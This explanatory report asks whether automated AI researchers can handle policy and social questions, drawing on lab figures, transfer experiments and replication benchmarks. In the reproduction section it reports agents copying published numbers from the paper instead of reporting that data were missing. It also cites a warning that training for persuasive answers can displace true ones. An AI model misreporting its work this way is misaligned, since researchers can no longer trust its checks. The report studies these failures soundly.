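# Are automated researchers likely to be competent at policy and social questions?

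## What the question is and why it arises now

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks, from the initial question or instruction to the written result, with little human help. AI companies have built such systems mostly for AI development, where they write software, run experiments on other AI models and write up the results. Policy and social questions are usually the work of economists, political scientists, forecasters and civil servants. They concern how people and institutions behave, what a policy would do, what will happen, and what a government or company should do about it. It is an open question whether a system that can make a piece of software run fifty times faster can also predict what a new law would do. The question became pressing in 2026, as AI took on a large part of AI research.

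### From language model to automated researcher

Every such system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by producing a continuation piece by piece. Learning to predict text is the first stage of training. The next is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this later stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

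Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's answers. Code can be scored by running it against tests, and a formal mathematical proof can be scored by proof-checking software. Training on checkable tasks means reinforcement learning on tasks like these, where a program can score the answer. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, the best score on a combined index of model capability rises almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. Laboratories began using reinforcement learning in earnest at around the same time. The timing alone does not establish the cause, but it fits the explanation in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay on AI tools that help people work out what is true, that coding systems are so good partly because developers can easily find out what works. Writing a policy memo is a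 hard-to-check task, which means there is no quick and reliable way to tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

A language model alone only produces text, and to do research it needs to act. A system that lets it act is called an agent, which *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) defines as a system that uses a language model as its source of reasoning and adds such things as a working memory or the use of tools. The program around the model is called the scaffold. It supplies the tools, the search engine, the repeated attempts and often a fixed procedure. A model that can search the web and try ten times may well outscore the same model answering once from memory, so a test score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

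### How much of AI research AI now does

The fullest figures come from Anthropic, and most of them are the company's own. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reported from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, and did not say how much of the code goes into use without human editing. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the increase for a typical engineer at eightfold and warned that even this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. The figures are good evidence about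 who writes the code, but much weaker evidence about how much faster the work gets done.

Research involves more than writing code, and Anthropic has a different measure for the rest. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did not operate fully on its own in any part of it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the same announcement, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and documents for July and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude placed the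 result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

That separate Claude is a model judge, a language model that grades or ranks other work. Model judges are common because they are cheap and can read thousands of documents in an afternoon. But a judge may miss the same errors as the system it grades, and those errors then don't affect the score. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced the measure, announced a plan to bring in outside evaluators with access to the company's internal data. Until they report, the 26% is an estimate Anthropic's models made by grading work that was also done by Anthropic's models.

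METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for some 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers also cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

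Other reported results are also limited to well-defined tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic reported that by April 2026 its best model made it about 52 times faster on average. In another trial, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but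 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic says people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, but it has early evidence that models are getting better at these choices too. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A model judge that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. These figures are useful for comparing models with each other, but they aren't a fair comparison of human and machine judgement, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

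This is close to what people in the field expected. The eight AI researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 disagreed a good deal about pace, but all thought that automation over the following five years would centre on writing and debugging code, and that choosing hypotheses and analysing results would come later. The newest systems still fall short in ordinary office conditions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

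### Five jobs

"Policy and social questions" is too broad a category to test anyone on, because it covers at least five jobs. A hypothetical bill in a parliament that would require AI companies to report serious accidents to a regulator can illustrate all of them.

1. *Reanalysing data.* A published study has examined a similar rule for hospitals, and its data are available. Someone has to rerun the analysis, look for mistakes, and see whether the finding survives other reasonable choices, such as leaving out one unusual region.
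2. *Predicting how people respond.* Would engineers report more accidents if the law promised them anonymity? An experiment could settle it. The job is to give the result in advance.
3. *Forecasting events.* How likely is it that parliament passes the law before the end of next year?
4. *Producing new policy research.* Perhaps nobody has compared the reporting rules in aviation, medicine and nuclear power with AI in mind. The researcher has to notice the gap, gather the material, and write a paper that tells experts something they did not know.
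5. *Advising on what to do.* The minister wants to know whether to back the bill, amend it or let it die.

The same well-read person might attempt all five of these tasks, but they require different skills, and someone can easily be good at one and not another. A forecaster can be right that the bill has a 10% chance of passing and have no idea whether it would prevent accidents. The forecaster only has to judge what will happen, while an adviser has to judge what would happen under each option, including those nobody will ever try, and then decide how much an avoided accident is worth against the cost of the paperwork. Similarly, a careful analyst can rerun the hospital study without error and never consider whether hospitals are a sensible comparison for AI companies.

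Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) draws a more general distinction between "building", which covers coding and AI research, and "understanding", which covers forecasting, policy development and strategy. Building usually offers quicker and clearer feedback, and precise mathematical models of it are easier to make and more useful. It also divides more readily into specialised parts, whereas understanding often means combining untidy information from many fields. Political bias is less of a problem in building too. The essay allows exceptions to all four points, and the five jobs include some. Reanalysis is part of the study of society, but it is much like building because the code either runs or crashes and the result can be compared with a published number. Forecasting is as untidy and political as any of the other jobs, yet every forecast gets a clear score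 once the date has passed. Advice can't be checked in these ways, because the minister will choose one course and nobody will observe the results of the others. A high score at one job is therefore, at most, a reason to test the next. The same caution applies to skill at coding, and whether that skill carries over to social questions is a separate dispute.

A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, compared with not having it. For example, a study might promise anonymity to some engineers, chosen at random, and not to others. If 30% of those who receive the promise report a staged accident, compared with 22% of those who don't, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points.

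Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfect agreement in pattern). Researchers often use it to compare predicted effects with measured ones, but it is easy to read too much into a high correlation, because it does not show whether the predictions are the right size. If three experiments produced effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicted 6, 12 and 18, the correlation would be 1 even though every prediction was three times too large. An agency could rely on such a model to pick the best of three letters, but not to decide whether any of them is worth the postage.

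A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing is in its training data. If a model is asked to predict an experiment whose results appeared before that date, it may reproduce the answer from its training data instead of predicting it. This is called leakage, a term that also covers an agent finding the answer online with a search engine. Leakage can make a poor predictor look excellent. Forethought suggested training models with strict historical cutoffs, so that researchers could test forecasting methods on past questions whose answers are not in the training data. A simpler remedy is to ask about things that have not happened yet and wait for the results.

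### Why the answer matters

Suppose that AI research doubles its pace while AI governance research, the study of the laws, institutions, agreements and company policies that should manage advanced AI, does not speed up. A team that needs two years to find out how a reporting rule works in practice would then publish after the laboratories had made what used to be four years of progress. This is only an illustration, because the doubling comes from METR's estimate, which concerns one company and well-defined tasks. But the risk that governance research will fall behind is clear enough, and the laboratories share the worry. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, so that social institutions and research on keeping AI under control can catch up. *Anthropic details practical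 metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company on the need to shrink the gap between what the laboratories know and what the public knows.

If automated researchers were as good at governance questions as at code, they could speed up policy and technical work at the same time. A Forethought essay suggests that companies could put steady effort into making their systems strong forecasters and strategic analysts, but could equally use them almost exclusively for technical work. It tentatively suggests that it would be better for understanding to stay ahead of new technologies, because they cause accidents and are misused by bad actors, and better understanding might reduce both dangers. Slow research is only one reason why policy lags, though, so parliaments would still need time to debate and regulators would still need time to hire.

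A system that only seemed competent would do a different kind of harm. Forethought warned that rewarding AI systems in training for answers people find helpful could easily produce persuasive answers instead of true ones, in exactly the areas where people are bad at telling the two apart. That risk applies to any plan to let AI systems work out the strategy for managing AI.

### What kinds of evidence there are

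Some researchers compare models before and after training on code and mathematics. This gives direct evidence on transfer, meaning whether improvement at one kind of task brings improvement at another. The other evidence comes from testing models on policy and social tasks, where the results get harder to check as the tasks get closer to what a minister wants.

Reanalysis of finished studies is one of the easier tests. Researchers can compare a system's result with the published one, or with the results of many human teams working from the same data. This shows whether the system can carry out an analysis competently, but little about whether it would have picked a question worth asking. Predictions of experiments can be checked against measured treatment effects to see how well a model knows the way people react on average, provided the results have not leaked to the model beforehand. A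 related method compares silicon samples, which are answers a model produces while playing survey respondents, with the answers of real people. It tests whether the model can reproduce the variety of a population as well as its average. Live forecasting protects best against leakage, since nobody has the answers yet, but its results are mostly about questions that events settle within weeks or months.

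A new research paper can show that a system can carry a project from idea to finished text, but whether the result is sound and worth having is a matter of reviewers' opinion. Similarly, experts who grade policy analysis and advice can tell whether a memo meets professional standards, but usually not whether following it would have worked. Tests and reports of failure, such as invented sources or advice slanted towards what the user already believes, show how these systems go wrong. It is harder to learn from these cases how often the systems fail in everyday use, because many of them come from people who were looking for failures.

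## Does skill at code and AI research carry over? Arguments and training comparisons

Much of social science is computer work. Reanalysing the hospital study on accident reporting means cleaning a data file, fitting a statistical model, debugging the program and searching for similar studies. Automated researchers already do this kind of work for AI experiments and would need little adjustment to do it with hospital data. In *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues warn against racing towards autonomous social scientists, but they suggest starting now with replicating studies, checking whether researchers followed their preregistered plans, and reviewing early drafts. Training on hard problems might also teach habits that are useful in any field, such as splitting a problem into parts, noticing mistakes and trying another approach. Models that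 score well on one test also tend to score well on very different ones, which may reflect a single underlying ability.

The opposing argument is that feedback on social questions is slow and sparse. No program can score advice on a reporting law, so a company that wants to train a model to give such advice needs a person or another model to grade it, and the training then rewards whatever persuades the grader. Much of the relevant knowledge is also missing from the text that models learn from. Programmers leave behind code, error messages and test results, but an experienced official rarely writes down which inspectors will really enforce a rule or what a committee chair would settle for in private.

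Even a patient grader with perfect records would struggle to score answers to social questions, because social scientists disagree about what a right answer looks like. Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status. One researcher measures it by a person's income, another by the family's income, and a third by some mixture of income, wealth, education and occupation. Each choice reflects a different theory of what status is. Some disagreements are about values, such as how to judge whether a score that predicts reoffending by prisoners is fair. One standard requires a "high risk" label to be right equally often in every group, another requires the mistakes to fall equally on every group, and the choice between them depends on whose harm matters more. Social science therefore has no direct equivalent of an accuracy score, and training a model towards one answer would require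 choosing between competing theories or values.

### Sorting the jobs by how people check them

These objections matter more for some jobs than for others. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is about the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, but its three categories of research apply more widely because they depend only on how people judge the work. In "number-go-up" research, which is common in AI development, people mainly ask whether some precise measurement improved. In "normal science", which for Carlsmith includes biology, physics and mathematics, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether a proof is correct. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor proofs help much, and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". This category includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate,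 where humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

Of the five kinds of work on policy and social questions, forecasting is closest to number-go-up. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 or 0) across many questions. A lower score is better. This works only for questions that are settled soon, so forecasting what AI will do to parliaments by 2060 is futurism. Reanalysing data and predicting experiments are normal science, with results that are easy to score. New policy research is on the border between normal science and conceptual research. Anyone can check a claim about how airlines report accidents, but whether AI companies resemble airlines is a matter for argument. Advice to the minister is mostly conceptual, because it requires deciding how much an avoided accident is worth.

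A commenter on the essay objected that normal science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found that some sources said nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb a chemical messenger, while others said about 10. The commenter thought the shorter figure measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two numbers, because the error is in an assumption, not the measurement. If such cases are common, training on measurable results will produce a good scientist only when it also happens to teach this kind of conceptual thinking.

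Carlsmith replied that the categories concern how people check a result, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was a large conceptual step, for example, but observations and mathematics could test it. The two agreed that ordinary science needs conceptual thinking and that companies will therefore have a commercial reason to make AI good at it. This is less reassuring for policy, because a drug company eventually learns whether a molecule works and can stop paying for bad ideas, while a ministry may never learn whether the advice it bought was good. The commenter also pointed out that people can usually check an AI system's claim that an analysis has a gap, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

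### Why scores on different tests rise together

Epoch AI has measured how closely models' rankings agree across 17 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Statistical methods can find a small number of hidden quantities that would account for a pattern like this. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single quantity accounts for about half of the variation in the scores behind Epoch's capability index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

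*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) came closer to policy work because four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional tasks or jobs with many steps and tools. It covered 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu hid one professional benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and the professional benchmarks did not form a separate group under a rule Zhu had set in advance. However, the eleven still included three professional benchmarks, so academic tests alone might predict professional work less well.

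Scores on different tasks could rise together without any transfer, so these findings are weaker evidence for it than they look. As Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, and a correlation doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a company has one team that trains its model on code and another that trains it on legal work, and neither kind of training improves the other skill. Each new model would still be better than the last at both, and over several years of releases the two scores would correlate almost perfectly.

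Real laboratories work somewhat like this. Epoch AI observes that developers invest heavily in specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. It distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on everything, from a "contingent" world, in which developers have to pay for each ability separately. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both.

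Release dates explain part of the pattern. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the range of uncertainty includes no drop at all. Epoch AI similarly warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

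Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. After overall ability, the next largest pattern in its data separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. The Claude models were better at acting as agents than their overall level would predict, and worse at images and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit had not spread evenly to other skills. However, the pattern was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

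### Training on mathematics or code and testing on something else

Experiments that train one model on mathematics or code alone, and then test its other skills, can do better than a correlation.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained several copies of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on mathematics problems only. They started from the base version, which had only learned to predict text. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Others learned by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 27.7 to 53.8, and the better of the imitation runs raised it to 49.8. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation, the reinforcement-learning copy rose from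 45.7 to 53.2, while the imitation copy fell to 21.1. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast when they examined more than 20 existing models.

This is encouraging for automated researchers, because much of their skill at code comes from reinforcement learning. But the gains outside mathematics were uneven. The two largest were on tests that the base model could barely do. Its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 on a planning test and from 10.0 to 28.2 on the conversation questions. Scores rose only from 37.6 to 40.2 on a test of medical questions and from 69.2 to 70.0 on instruction following. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the form the test expects, so part of the apparent transfer may just be the model learning to use that form.

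*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by choosing models that could already follow basic instructions. It compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on tests that included law, finance and medicine, which are closer to policy work. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge-heavy tests.

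Those 18 models differ in many ways besides the subject of their training, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, the first on mathematics, the second on code and the third on a mixture of other subjects. The mathematics copy gained about 3 points on mathematics and lost about 2 across everything else. The code copy also got worse at the knowledge-heavy tests. Oddly, so did the copy trained on other subjects, even though it improved at mathematics. *Breaking Barriers* explains these results by proposing that mathematics and code share a way of reasoning, whereas law, medicine and finance each have their own. If that is right, an automated researcher could become good at economics and remain poor at law.

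Individual models varied widely around these averages, though, from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24 on subjects outside their training. All 18 models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers picked most of them in April 2025. A laboratory's best model in late 2026 has had far more varied training, and nobody outside the laboratories can rerun that training with the code left out.

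Other experiments suggest why training on one subject helps with some subjects and not others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested reinforcement learning on six subjects and found that mathematics, code and science improved readily even when the practice problems came from other subjects. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four subjects improved a small model's mathematics, but its logic and puzzle-solving hardly improved without direct practice. One explanation is that models' original training text already includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and reinforcement learning brings out the ability they gained from it. That text also includes plenty of economics and politics, so if the explanation is right, practice at code may help there too. But such practice would not bring out knowledge the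 text never contained, such as an official's sense of which inspectors will enforce a rule.

All of these tests have fairly definite answers, unlike a policy memo. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended answers in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same learning procedure. Some copies trained on questions with known answers, and a checker scored only the final answer. Another copy trained on ordinary chatbot requests, and the whole response was scored by a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to predict which answers people will like.

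| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics problems, answer checked | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, answer checked | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chatbot requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The open-ended columns give the percentage of comparisons in which a model judge preferred the copy's answer to a fixed rival's. Mathematics training raised these scores a good deal, but the copy trained on mathematics still scored far below the one trained on chatbot requests. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, did not close the gap, reaching only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. By contrast, training on chatbot requests improved mathematics scores nearly as much as mathematics training did.

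The winning copy had an advantage because it was trained to produce answers that one model rated highly and was then tested by another model. So Yin and colleagues have good evidence that training on tasks with checkable answers leaves out much of what readers like. Correctness matters more in a policy memo, and they have less evidence that the better-liked answers were more correct.

### Understanding people and imitating them

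A policy adviser needs to work out what other people believe and want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in nine models, five that reason step by step before answering and four that don't. The reasoning models did better on one of three benchmarks, worse on another in every pairing, and had mixed results on the third. That third benchmark includes long chains of belief, such as "Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carla knows", and more reasoning lowered scores there. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest.

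The test conditions may account for some of this. Where they could, the researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 8,000 characters of English. On the belief-chain benchmark, the errors of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so the limit may have cut off some of its answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable and proposes that training on checkable problems makes models more reliable at these tasks without giving them new ways to reason. On either view, the improvement falls far short of the one in mathematics.

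Predicting how engineers would respond to a promise of anonymity also requires a feel for ordinary human behaviour, including its mistakes and disagreements. Here training on correct answers could do harm, because people often give incorrect ones. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality questions and opinion surveys, and had 45 models predict what share of a group chose each answer. They measured the error by total variation distance (TVD): add up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares, and halve the total. If P stands for people's real answers, Q for the model's prediction and U for an even split between the options, the score is

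S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

Suppose 70% of people say yes and 30% say no. An even split is off by 0.20. A model that predicts 62% and 38% is off by 0.08, so it scores 60. A perfect prediction scores 100, and anything worse than an even split scores below zero. (In practice the researchers averaged the bottom half of the fraction over each dataset, because it would be zero whenever people really did split evenly.)

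The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference. Claude's score fell to 39.5, and a higher reasoning setting raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0. The researchers suspect that deliberate reasoning is poorly suited to simulating people who answer by rule of thumb. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Eight models is a small sample, and correlation doesn't establish causation, but the difference fits the idea that wide reading matters more here than mathematical skill.

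The researchers compared 13 base models with versions trained to be helpful assistants. On questions where nearly everyone gives the same answer, assistant training improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as opinions became more divided, and on the most divided questions the training lowered the score, probably because it teaches a model to settle on the one best response. This matters for policy work because ministers mostly need help with questions on which people disagree.

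In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that post-training consistently made models worse at predicting human behavior. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. For each response, they measured the probability a model gave to what the person did. Base models beat their assistant versions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations and their reasoning versions by 0.14. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the gap for assistants grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer assistants are worse than older ones.

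The two studies seem to conflict, because the larger assistant models in SimBench did better overall than their base versions. This is probably because the researchers collected answers differently. In SimBench the assistants stated percentages, whereas Binz and colleagues looked at the probabilities inside the model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, showed that these can differ widely. They told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 attempts, but described the proportions correctly when asked. An assistant may therefore be able to describe how opinion divides and still fail to reproduce that division when it plays one respondent after another.

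Jang and colleagues also traced the problem through OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The average error, again in total variation distance, was 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, to 0.411 after training on which answers people prefer, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which added the least. In another model family, further training of a base model on a vast amount of text, much of it code, lowered the error slightly, from 0.203 to 0.168, while the assistant version's error was 0.540. Most of the added error comes from training the model to be an assistant, and very little from training it to program.

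Training can also improve a model's predictions of people. Researchers made Centaur by further training a model on records of psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues found that this improved its predictions on experiments it had not seen by 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the loss from reasoning training. On SimBench, the largest Centaur scored 8.5. This was better than its base model but well below the 16.6 of the ordinary assistant version, which was better at questions where people agree. Training on experiments and training as an assistant help in different ways, so a developer who wanted an automated researcher with a good sense of how people behave would probably need both, as well as the training that makes it good at code.

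## Reanalysing finished social science

If coding skill helps with any question about society, it should help with reanalysis. A reanalyst could do three things with the hospital study on accident reporting. The easiest is to run the original code on the original data and check whether it produces the published tables. A harder task is to write new code from the paper's description of its method, without using the original code. The hardest is to gather data from other hospitals and see whether the finding holds there. Researchers usually call work on the original data "reproduction" and work on new data "replication". The difference matters because a study's results can be perfectly reproducible even if the study was badly designed.

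### Running the authors' code

Finished code can be hard to rerun because it may refer to a folder that existed only on the author's laptop, or need a version of a statistics program that no longer installs. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle such problems. They set 221 tasks based on 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Before including a result, they ran the code three times by hand and checked that the result was the same each time, so that a wrong answer could be attributed to the agent rather than the original code. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct answer to those was to say so.

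The agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. They worked without human help or web search, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks on which the agent produced no answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks correctly identified | 100% | 100% |
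| Impossible tasks correctly identified when the agent also had the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Claude Code repaired all the broken code it encountered. Codex often got stuck on missing software or on file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. These problems explain only part of its lower score, since it also got wrong about a quarter of the tasks it finished. The researchers had to give Codex extra instructions because it did not reliably repair code in their set-up, so a different scaffold might have narrowed the gap.

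Agents were much worse at this work not long ago. On the hardest part of CORE-Bench, which covers computer science, medicine and social science, the best agent scored 19% in 2024, and a later one running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. The best score on REPRO-Bench, which covers only social science, was 36.6%. However, these tests use different papers, and REPRO-Bench includes studies that don't reproduce at all, so some of the difference in scores comes from the tests.

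Memory of the published results probably explains little of the agents' success. Both did about equally well on papers from before and after their training cutoffs. When the researchers removed all names from the materials and asked Claude Code to identify each paper, it got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for only 11.1% of the papers.

The last row of the table is more worrying. Giving Claude Code the published paper raised its overall accuracy by about one percentage point, but it then often took the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing. The sample is small, with ten tasks tried three times each, but the main reason to reproduce a study is to catch numbers that nobody can obtain from the data. An agent that copies those numbers will pass the papers it should flag. A simple remedy is to withhold the results from the agent until it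 has finished.

### Writing new code from the paper's description

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, hid the published results from their agents, which in early trials had often copied results when they could see them. The researchers had a language model describe each paper's methods without the findings, and they removed the numbers from a copy of each results table. The agent received the description, the empty tables and the original data. It had to write its own code and fill in the tables, and a program then compared them with the published ones cell by cell.

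The study used 48 papers, from economics and political science journals, that human reproducers had already confirmed as fully reproducible. It tested four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model GLM-5) in several scaffolds. The three best combinations of model and scaffold matched the published direction of an effect about 85–91% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

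The best combination was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. More than 80% of its estimates fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, and the usual margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side. Suppose the hospital study found that reporting rules cut accidents by 8%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Any answer between about 2% and 14% would then count as a match. This is a lenient standard for reproduction, because the agent uses the same data as the original study, so sampling variation can't explain a difference between their estimates.

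The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5.4 did worse in two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, than in OpenCode, where its runs were much longer and more expensive.

Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace the mismatches, and found that most came from papers that described their methods incompletely, and fewer from agents that misunderstood or ignored the description. Because a model did the tracing, this finding is only a rough guide, but a closer look at one study supports it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked newer versions of Claude Code and Codex to recover 72 estimates from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched the published numbers. With only a description of the methods, they matched about 1% or fewer exactly, though Claude Code got the direction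 and statistical significance right for 69% of the estimates and Codex for 78%.

Part of the trouble was that one survey used the number 999,996 to mark people who had not stated their household income, and neither the article nor its supplement explained how to treat it. An analyst who left it in would be counting those people as having incomes of nearly a million. Three other choices of this kind were also unrecorded, so a human working from the same description would have had to guess too. Together, these choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

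Agents also make mistakes, and these can be hard to notice. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with ordinary chatbots at writing code for economic statistics. Using an agent removed almost all the "loud" failures, in which the code crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the "silent" ones, in which the code runs and returns a wrong number. Most of the remaining errors were therefore silent. A reproduction can expose such an error by comparing the result with the published number, but a new study has no published number to check against.

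### Testing the claim on new data

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on replication, using 39 published claims that human teams had already tried to replicate on new data. The human attempts came from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. To count as replicated, a claim generally needed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty claims met the standard and 19 did not. This mix is useful because an agent that approved everything would score 100% on a test made up only of sound papers, but would score 51% on this one.

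Given the paper and the claim, the agent has to extract the details of the original study, search the web for suitable new data, write a plan, run the analysis and decide whether the claim held up. The researchers divided this work into 3,128 checkpoints and graded the agents' work at each one against the human teams' records. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The agents designed and ran analyses effectively but struggled to find new data.

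A single overall score could easily hide that weakness, because planning accounts for 1,170 of the checkpoints and finding data for only 86, or less than 3%. The benchmark also supplies suitable data for the later stages, so a failed search does not spoil the rest of the work as it would in a real project. For the 19 claims that came from experiments, getting new data meant running the experiment again, which cannot be done through a web search.

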